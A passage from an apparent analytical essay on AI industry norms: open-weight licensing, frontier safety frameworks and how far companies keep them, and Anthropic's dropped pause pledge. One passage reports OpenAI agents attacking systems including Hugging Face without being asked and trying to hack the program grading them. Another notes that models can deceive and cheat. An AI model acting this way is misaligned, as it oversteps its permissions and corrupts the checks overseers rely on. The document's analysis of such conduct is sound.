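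Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the largest Llama 3.1, nearly four times the threshold, so that model couldn't have been exempt under any licence. The smaller versions fell below the threshold, but under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts companies with more than a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's cap of 700 million users, which OSI had criticised two years earlier, would therefore have disqualified them. The revenue limit for Muse Spark Open seems likely to disqualify that model too.

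OSI had worried that European regulators would write their own definition, and in effect they did. They agreed with OSI about licences but required much less data. A third definition, which OpenUK described in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (2025), requires even less.

| | Weights | Training code | Training data | What users may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI's AI definition | Required | Required | Share open data; locate or describe the rest | Use, study, modify and share for any purpose |
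| EU exemption | Required | Not required | Published summary | Access, use, modify and distribute |
| Open Weight Definition | Required | Not required | Not required | Use and share |
| Llama licences | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Use, modify and share, except for some companies and purposes |

The exemption saves a developer some paperwork, and only on models below the frontier. Meta's persistence also began before the Act was final, so the exemption is a weak explanation for it. Reputation among developers is a more likely explanation.

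### DeepSeek and the pressure to publish weights

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, published the weights of its R1 model. R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI charged for. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive in software, which does not limit the number of users or forbid any purposes. It also described its training method in a paper, but did not release the training data. In February the OSI website carried the headline *DeepSeek goes beyond "open weights" AI with plans for source code release* (2025).

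DeepSeek did more in a week to advance the argument that leading models should be available for download than Meta had done in years of making it. At the end of January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the highest priority.

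OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. It had postponed the release for more safety tests, in which its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The letters "oss" usually stand for open-source software, and OpenAI chose a standard open-source licence. But it described the model as "open-weight" and did not release the training data or training code. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model whose weights it did not release.

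Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese companies also published weights. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that, in October 2026, beat every Western one except Muse Spark Open and a model by the American start-up Reflection. American politicians and executives came to treat this as a national problem. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asked for lower barriers to open-source AI so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones, as Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

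Competition explains much of this without the need for a norm. A developer that few foreign customers know, or trust with their data, can win users by letting them run its model themselves. Moonshot and others have since begun asking large businesses that host their models for a share of the hosting revenue, which we would hardly expect from companies that publish weights on principle.

### Which norm won

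Meta failed to change what "open source" officially means. OSI kept its definition, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences like Llama's. OpenAI avoided the term in 2025, and Meta's own researchers avoided it for Muse Spark Open. Unlike developers who followed OSI's definition, Meta had to keep defending its usage. We can't be sure that criticism caused Meta's change of label, since Zuckerberg was still using "open source" freely two months earlier.

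Meta did better in everyday speech. The Open Source Initiative complained in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that many people still said "open source AI" when they meant only open weights. Reuters used both terms in the same story. A newspaper reader who hears that a model is open source will probably assume it can be downloaded for free, and Llama could be. Apart from losing the exemption, Meta faced no penalty from courts or customers for using the term this way, and it kept doing so for years despite public criticism.

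"Open weights" has wider acceptance. Developers use it, and the Open Source Initiative seems to accept it, as the title of its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) suggests. Like the names in Centola's experiments, the term is easy to adopt, because a company gives up almost nothing by using it. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects that the term benefits from the good reputation of open source, while open-weight models offer few of its advantages. The term does accurately describe what the developer has published, but it leaves out the licence. DeepSeek's R1 and Muse Spark Open therefore share a label, even though a large company may use R1 freely and has to negotiate to use Muse Spark Open.

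OSI's authority has suffered as well. When it appointed a new director in April 2026, FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) described a community still uneasy about the AI definition. Its members found it much easier to agree that Llama wasn't open source than to agree on what would qualify. That November, two years after publishing the definition, OSI began a series of meetings on the definition's future, which it announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

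Releasing weights is common but only partly passes the four tests. Many developers endorse it, and at least one, OpenAI, changed its conduct under pressure from rivals. But developers that refuse face no noticeable penalty. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, and its customers don't seem to mind. Developers also make excuses for both choices. Meta explained why it kept Muse Wonder closed and why Muse Spark Open was safe to release, so neither openness nor caution is yet accepted without a defence.

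Most large developers that publish weights now publish those of a model weaker than their best. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and Meta with Muse Spark Open. Meta published its best models while it was trying to catch up, but kept Muse Wonder closed when, by Lambert's account, only Anthropic's best model was clearly ahead of it. A company with few paying customers loses the least by publishing. The Chinese developers have not yet faced the same choice, because their models are still some months behind. If one of them takes the lead and still publishes its weights, that will be much better evidence of a norm than any release by a company that was behind.

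## Do companies act on the safety commitments they adopt?

Between September 2023 and December 2025, twelve AI companies published policies on how they would test their models for catastrophic risks and respond to the results. On the persuasion view, this is a success, because one company set an example and others copied it. On the delay view, the companies published the policies to discourage legislation, and we should expect them to have carried on much as before. The number of policies fits both views equally well, but the views differ on what the companies did after publishing them.

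### How the promises spread

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

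In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and pictures and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The last two promises, to research AI's risks to society and to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, were much looser.

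At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further: each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which risks it would consider intolerable. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight signatories, IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu.

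In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and attributed their ratings mostly to Chinese regulation. The frameworks have therefore spread mainly among American companies. Chinese models without one may still be checked, because companies in China have to register public chatbots with the government.

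### What a framework contains

Under most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has it or comes close. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, a model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic can't test this directly, so it gives novices related tasks, with and without the model's help, and compares how they do. It also checks whether the model can do parts of the work itself. A model that crosses the threshold needs better protection against theft of its weights, and filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is similar, but its baseline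 is the tools a novice could have used in 2021.

The twelve documents differ more than their shared name suggests. METR found that all of them describe safeguards for releasing a model, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight specify when the company would stop developing a model. Cohere's framework deals mostly with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory output, rather than the catastrophes that Anthropic had in mind when it hoped for a race to the top.

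### Scoring the White House promises

The most detailed test of whether companies kept their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest by discussion with the whole team.

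The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen got nothing. (One of the paper's tables gives 23 per cent, because it awards full marks to Palantir, which the introduction lists among the zeros.)

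A zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it published nothing about it. Seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to tell the public anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against spies. A company with excellent security for its weights that it never mentions may well score lower than one with mediocre security and a web page about it. Meta also scored zero, but it published the weights of its main models anyway.

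Some points are equally hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. Every company got a point for belonging to a consortium run by a US government institute, and another for describing what its models can do, which companies also do to sell them. A company that makes only text models could therefore get 6 of the 30 points, or 20 per cent, with almost no effort.

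Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The difference can't be credited to the Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it the same month they signed the White House commitments, and all four were already large developers with safety staff. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024. Some companies also earned a point just for being members, because the Forum counted as a place to share information about risks. The commitments also suit companies that train large models. Salesforce and Palantir mostly didn't, so they had fewer model weights to protect and less to report.

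Early signatories also scored higher than later ones, at 69 per cent against 45 per cent for the September group. But six of the seven early signatories are the Forum's members, so this is largely the same pattern. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, no better than Palantir.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades developers more broadly. For its July 2026 edition, seven academics and campaigners assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel thought the companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the final decision. It also accused Anthropic,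 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier pledges to pause.

News organisations widely reported this as a retreat from safety. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR stations carried on 7 July, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both describe this index, so they aren't separate evidence.

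The grades are also a poor measure of whether companies keep their commitments, because the reviewers graded against their own demanding view of adequate safety. A company could keep every promise and still get a D because it had promised too little. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself had organised. The index is more useful for comparing companies, and it roughly agrees with Wang and colleagues on this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are ahead of the rest in both, although the two studies used different questions and covered different years.

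### Reports that came late or never

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety report, so a missing report is easier to judge than a grade. Developers usually publish one with each important new model. The report, called a "system card" or "model card", describes the tests they ran and what they found.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without publishing any safety results. It was arguably the most capable model in the world at the time. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but none had appeared a week later. Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, which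 an expert on AI governance called "meager", as Fortune reported. A fuller report came in late June. Google also acknowledged that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release.

British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust that August, in a letter organised by PauseAI. They asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment when the public can use a model, which would have stopped it from excusing a release as only experimental. Google denied that it had broken its word. A minister was milder, saying that the government expected companies to "stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was talking to developers about their frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

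Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, weeks after launching it. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 with no card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published a short one about six weeks later.

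Some of these cases are worse than others. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's own reasoning models, so OpenAI had a fair argument that the commitments didn't apply to it. Google had no such argument for its best model. It could reply that the commitments set no deadline for a report, but a report published after millions of people have started using a model can't inform the decision to release it. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. The Seoul commitments require companies to be open about how they carry out their promises but don't mention model cards.

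These disputes were all about what the norm requires. When Google and OpenAI made excuses, neither said that safety reports are pointless, so reporting looks like a real norm on the second of the four tests. It does much less well on the third. Google got some bad press and an angry letter over the delay, but there is no sign that it lost customers or contracts.

### When outsiders find a problem

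A company that publishes reports may still ignore what other people discover about its models. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and independent testers. Of the 1,120 findings in these evaluations, they judged that 179 pointed to a significant risk by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

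As with Wang and colleagues' zeros, some of this apparent inaction is probably unreported action. A response counted only if it credited the evaluation that prompted it, so a developer that quietly fixed a flaw, or fixed it in the next model without saying who found it, looks the same as one that did nothing. Keeping quiet may have been right if the details would help attackers. But unreported fixes are unlikely to account for all of the 86 per cent, and drug and aircraft makers usually have to tell regulators whether they have fixed a known hazard.

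Outside testing is fairly limited. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were the developers' own. Some outside evaluators also received money from the developers they helped evaluate. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* concluded that rigorous audits of developers' safety claims didn't yet exist. Most outside testers measure what a model can do. Far fewer examine how the company makes decisions, which is where we would expect to find any gap between its policies and its actions.

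Companies have made some progress since then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report and let it publish its conclusions without their approval. METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Still, a company that cared only about appearances would have little reason to give outsiders this access and let them publish what they liked. No law required the companies to do this. The delay view doesn't easily explain why they agreed, unless they expected to look good.

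### Which practices would exist without the pledges?

If a company did 15 of the 30 actions that Wang and colleagues score before it signed the pledge, and 18 afterwards, it would score 60 per cent, but at most 10 percentage points of that could be due to the pledge. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so we don't know how much to subtract from their scores for what they were already doing.

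The best performers were probably already doing much of what they promised in the White House commitments. Months before those commitments, in March 2023, OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-4, after paying outside experts to attack the model. In April it announced rewards for people who found security flaws in its products. Adobe and Microsoft had helped to found a coalition on labelling digital media in 2021, and most of the companies that later scored well on labelling followed its standard. This may be why the companies were willing to sign. Promising to do what it already does requires little change from a company, so its threshold in the threshold model is close to zero.

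The Seoul commitments allow a better test, because they asked for a document that most signatories didn't have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only three of the sixteen original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published a framework beforehand. Seven others later published one, and six of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) did so in the first ten days of February 2025, right before the agreed deadline. It is very unlikely that six companies in different countries would have finished such a document in the same ten days without the promise. Meeting the deadline doesn't show that they were persuaded, however, and the six signatories that missed it faced few consequences.

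There is also some evidence, though thinner, that frameworks changed conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy required, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold described above. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice make a weapon. Such safeguards include filters that cost money to run and sometimes annoy legitimate users by refusing harmless questions about biology. A company whose policy didn't affect its work would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, and the evidence was too uncertain for outsiders to prove it wrong.

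Perhaps both companies would have added the filters without a framework, since neither wants to be known for a chatbot that helped a terrorist. The frameworks plausibly changed the timing. They made the companies decide in advance what evidence would be enough to justify safeguards, so staff who wanted them didn't have to win the whole argument again in the weeks before a launch. Interviews with AI ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* suggest that this is when such arguments are hardest to win.

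We can't reliably compare AI companies that made pledges with those that didn't, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies, because the AI companies that made no pledges also tend to publish the least. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain, partly because so little information about compliance is public, and that seems right. The Seoul pledge fairly clearly produced documents, and a few of them probably changed how the companies that wrote them released particular models. There is very little evidence either way for the other companies.

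### Precise promises and vague ones

Whether anyone can catch a company breaking a promise depends heavily on how the promise is worded. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to test its models at least every three months. In October 2024 it reported that its latest tests had finished three days late, along with other lapses, such as leaving out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. These lapses were minor, and we know about them only because the promise contained a number and Anthropic chose to disclose them.

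Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what the White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" meant. They looked for a named team with either adequate resources or some authority, and found one at only two of the sixteen companies, Google and Inflection. Any of the other fourteen could argue that its team was empowered in some other sense. The same commitment asks companies to protect children, which is so broad that Meta can be said to have both kept and broken it. Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, but encryption on its apps also stops anyone from detecting some abuse.

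Most frameworks are closer to the second kind of promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Low scores are not very surprising, since nuclear power has had decades to work out its rules. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

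These scores measure what the companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. But Stelling and colleagues found that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common at the points that matter most, such as whether to stop developing a model. A company that has promised only to consider something can hardly break its promise. Such wording suits both a company that wants to delay legislation and an honest company that doesn't yet know which tests will be useful, and readers can't distinguish the two from the wording alone.

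A company can also loosen a precise commitment after missing it. After its three-day delay, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that the old schedule led to rushed and worse tests, which is quite believable. But under the new rule, the same late tests would have been nearly three months early.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and traces what happened to each commitment. When companies changed an existing commitment in substance, they weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere 75 per cent of the time. For example, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. DeepMind said in its announcement of the next version that it had sharpened its definitions, but that version refers only to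 "historical rates" and gives no number.

The 75 per cent figure somewhat overstates the weakening because it leaves out the 173 new commitments the companies added, a third of them in a single revision by Meta. If we include these, slightly under half of all the changes were weakenings. The count also gives a reworded footnote the same weight as an abandoned principle. Zhu relied on AI models, including to check the first round of coding, and had no second human coder, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

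Companies explained eight of these revisions, but their explanations left out 64 per cent of the changes, or 30 per cent if a vague mention of the general area counts as disclosing a change. Companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70 per cent) than a strengthening (52 per cent). Zhu takes this as a sign of decoupling, though not necessarily of bad faith, since the people who write such summaries may be keener to describe what they have added.

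This makes compliance harder to measure. If a company rewrites a promise before acting against it, its conduct will still match its policy, and an auditor who reads only the latest version will find nothing wrong. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show every edit in its smaller revisions, but it published none for its largest, version 3.0 of February 2026. That version loosened the promise to pause, and Zhu counted 86 substantive changes in it.

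## Do safety commitments last when they become costly?

In 2025 Anthropic could keep its safety promises by paying for filters and better security, and still remain among the leading developers. Keeping a promise to stop training would be a much greater sacrifice, because a company that stops for six months while its rivals carry on may lose customers, staff and the influence it hoped to use for safety. On the persuasion view, such a promise can survive if enough people inside and outside the company believe in it, while on the enforcement view, the company will drop it unless an outsider can make breaking it worse for the company than keeping it.

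In 2023 Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment, promising to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Less than seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, and in November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model.

### The promise and its escape clause

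Anthropic's original policy grouped the safeguards it required into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is the set of filters and security measures that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined. If a model was about to need the next level of safeguards and they weren't ready, the company would pause.

Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the policy had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it so that the company could lower its own safeguards if any other developer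 was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

The wider clause has a sensible rationale. Suppose a rival releases an unfiltered model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Anyone who wants such help will use that model, so Anthropic's filters would prevent few attacks while still annoying its customers. But the clause made the promise weakest in a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would be hardest to keep and perhaps most needed.

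### What version 3.0 changed

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. It changed what Anthropic promised to do about more capable models but did not remove any existing safeguards.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if safeguards are not ready, subject to the escape clause | Promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Weapons safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Required |
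| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable | A similar case recommended for the whole industry |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular public report | A public Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them.

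In each Risk Report, Anthropic must say how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally. The company may conclude that the risk from AI is high and go ahead anyway, partly because its own models add little to the danger others already pose. In that case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, must approve the report. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has also removed important information from the public version.

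Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so if one paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose, because it expected that keeping the promise would require too great a sacrifice.

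The argument is plausible, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, nobody will pause. It also assumes that a pause wouldn't change what rivals do. A pause by a leading company would be a dramatic warning, and might persuade a government or another developer to act. Nobody knows how likely that is, and a company that would lose billions by pausing has a reason to think it unlikely.

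### What Anthropic says worked, and what didn't

In its announcement, Anthropic judged that the original policy had pushed it to develop better safeguards, especially the filters. It found that it could run ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Other developers had copied the policy, and some had added similar filters against biological weapons. Governments had also begun to require safety frameworks by law.

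The plan to build agreement about the risks mostly failed. Anthropic had expected a model to cross a threshold clearly enough to convince outsiders, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies ended, stronger models were available. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but uncertainty about the risk was a weak argument for asking a rival to do the same.

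Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards, but it found that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of those safeguards may be more than any company can achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

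This last point is weaker than it looks as a reason for dropping the promise to pause. The old policy already required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't build a safeguard. The change was that a pause now looked likely, and Anthropic no longer thought it would help.

Anthropic kept the parts of the policy that it had found it could follow without giving up too much. This fits the argument that norms spread and last more easily when they require little sacrifice.

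### Did Anthropic break its word?

Some critics accused Anthropic of making its promise look firmer than it was. Williams and Freund think many people took the pause commitment as binding despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the old commitments to pause as "implied", while others argue that they were stronger.

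Anthropic openly withdrew the promise before a pause was due, so it did not break it in the ordinary sense. But the charge of overselling seems fair. People who joined or supported the company because of the pause commitment have lost as much as if it had been broken, and they will probably trust the next promise less.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a Risk Report would cause less outcry than breaking a promise. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

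Williams and Freund became more positive after further study, mainly because they thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have fallen behind and lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option and welcome the reports and the roadmap, though they note that Anthropic is mostly evaluating itself. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought less had been lost.

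This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it suggests that the norm was weak. If even sympathetic experts didn't expect the leading promoter of pause commitments to pause, rivals probably had little reason to rely on its promise.

### Other companies' clauses about rivals

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on competitors. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 says that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others follow similar rules. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully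 add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic wrote a wider escape clause in October 2024, making it the third leading developer to write such a clause in about six months. Companies can evidently adopt similar exceptions as quickly as similar promises, although each may have reached the same conclusion independently.

Other clauses in Anthropic's third version instead make the company stricter. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations, both involving AI that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then match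 their safeguards, or wait until it can. A weaker clause requires it to make a significant effort to copy a better safeguard that a single rival has introduced at similar cost, but not to delay anything.

The first two situations leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of one careful rival and one careless one. It has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are safe, so it has not promised to delay. This kind of situation is probably normal, since Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

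The clauses also differ in what happens when a company is unsure about its rivals, as it usually will be. OpenAI can't loosen its safeguards until it confirms that the danger has changed, while Anthropic doesn't have to delay unless it has strong evidence about its rivals.

### How conditional promises hold together or unravel

A conditional promise can be much stronger than it sounds. If two companies each promise to be careful as long as the other is, neither can gain a lasting advantage by cheating, provided the other finds out in time to respond.

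Suppose two developers choose every three months whether to hold back or rush. If both hold back, each gains 6. If only one rushes, it gains 9 and the other loses 5. If both rush, neither gains anything. Each has promised to hold back until it catches the other rushing, and to rush from then on.

A developer that rushes gains 9 if its rival notices after one quarter, and nothing after that. Holding back would have gained it 12 over two quarters. If the rival takes a year to notice, rushing gains 36, and holding back takes seven quarters to gain more. So the promise is worth keeping only if rivals can detect a breach quickly, or if the race will last long enough for future gains to matter. AI that speeds up AI research threatens the second condition, because a developer may hope that a year's head start will put it permanently ahead.

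Whether safeguards last also depends on where companies start. Suppose three developers will each use strict safeguards as long as both of the others do. If all three start with strict safeguards, they will keep them. But if they all start with loose ones, none will tighten first, even though each would tighten if the others did. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and reserve the right to loosen them, but now starts from looser ones and offers to tighten them. If every company adopted the newer policy, they could all wait for one another indefinitely, like the firms in Granovetter's stalled industry.

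Commitments can also break down because of a mistake. If one developer wrongly believes that another has weakened its safeguards and weakens its own in response, a third then has a real reason to do the same. Outside inspectors could prevent such mistakes and catch real breaches sooner.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He distinguished this from a halt because training would continue. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it.

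Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and had been advancing much faster since the summer. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar tendencies could take over much of the internet.

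In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous agents from existing models. He later thought an extra year or two would be very useful, because models could by then deceive and cheat well enough for researchers to study how to prevent such behavior.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, similar to the access some bank supervisors have inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second raised legal difficulties, and within a week chatbot subscribers had sued several AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

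The plan fits the argument of Anthropic's February policy. If slowing down alone is useless, the obvious next step is to ask the other companies to slow down too. The plan also deals with the detection problem, because evaluators inside each company could tell the others whether everyone was keeping to the limits.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay the day it appeared. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown but wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

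Four leading developers agreed within nine hours, but this is weaker evidence of a cascade than it seems, because each endorsement was only a sentence or two long and the essay was not the only pressure on them. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Former researchers were issuing public warnings and employees were resigning. Members of Congress wanted to stay in session to pass something before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, as the delay view would predict.

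### Why many people distrusted the companies

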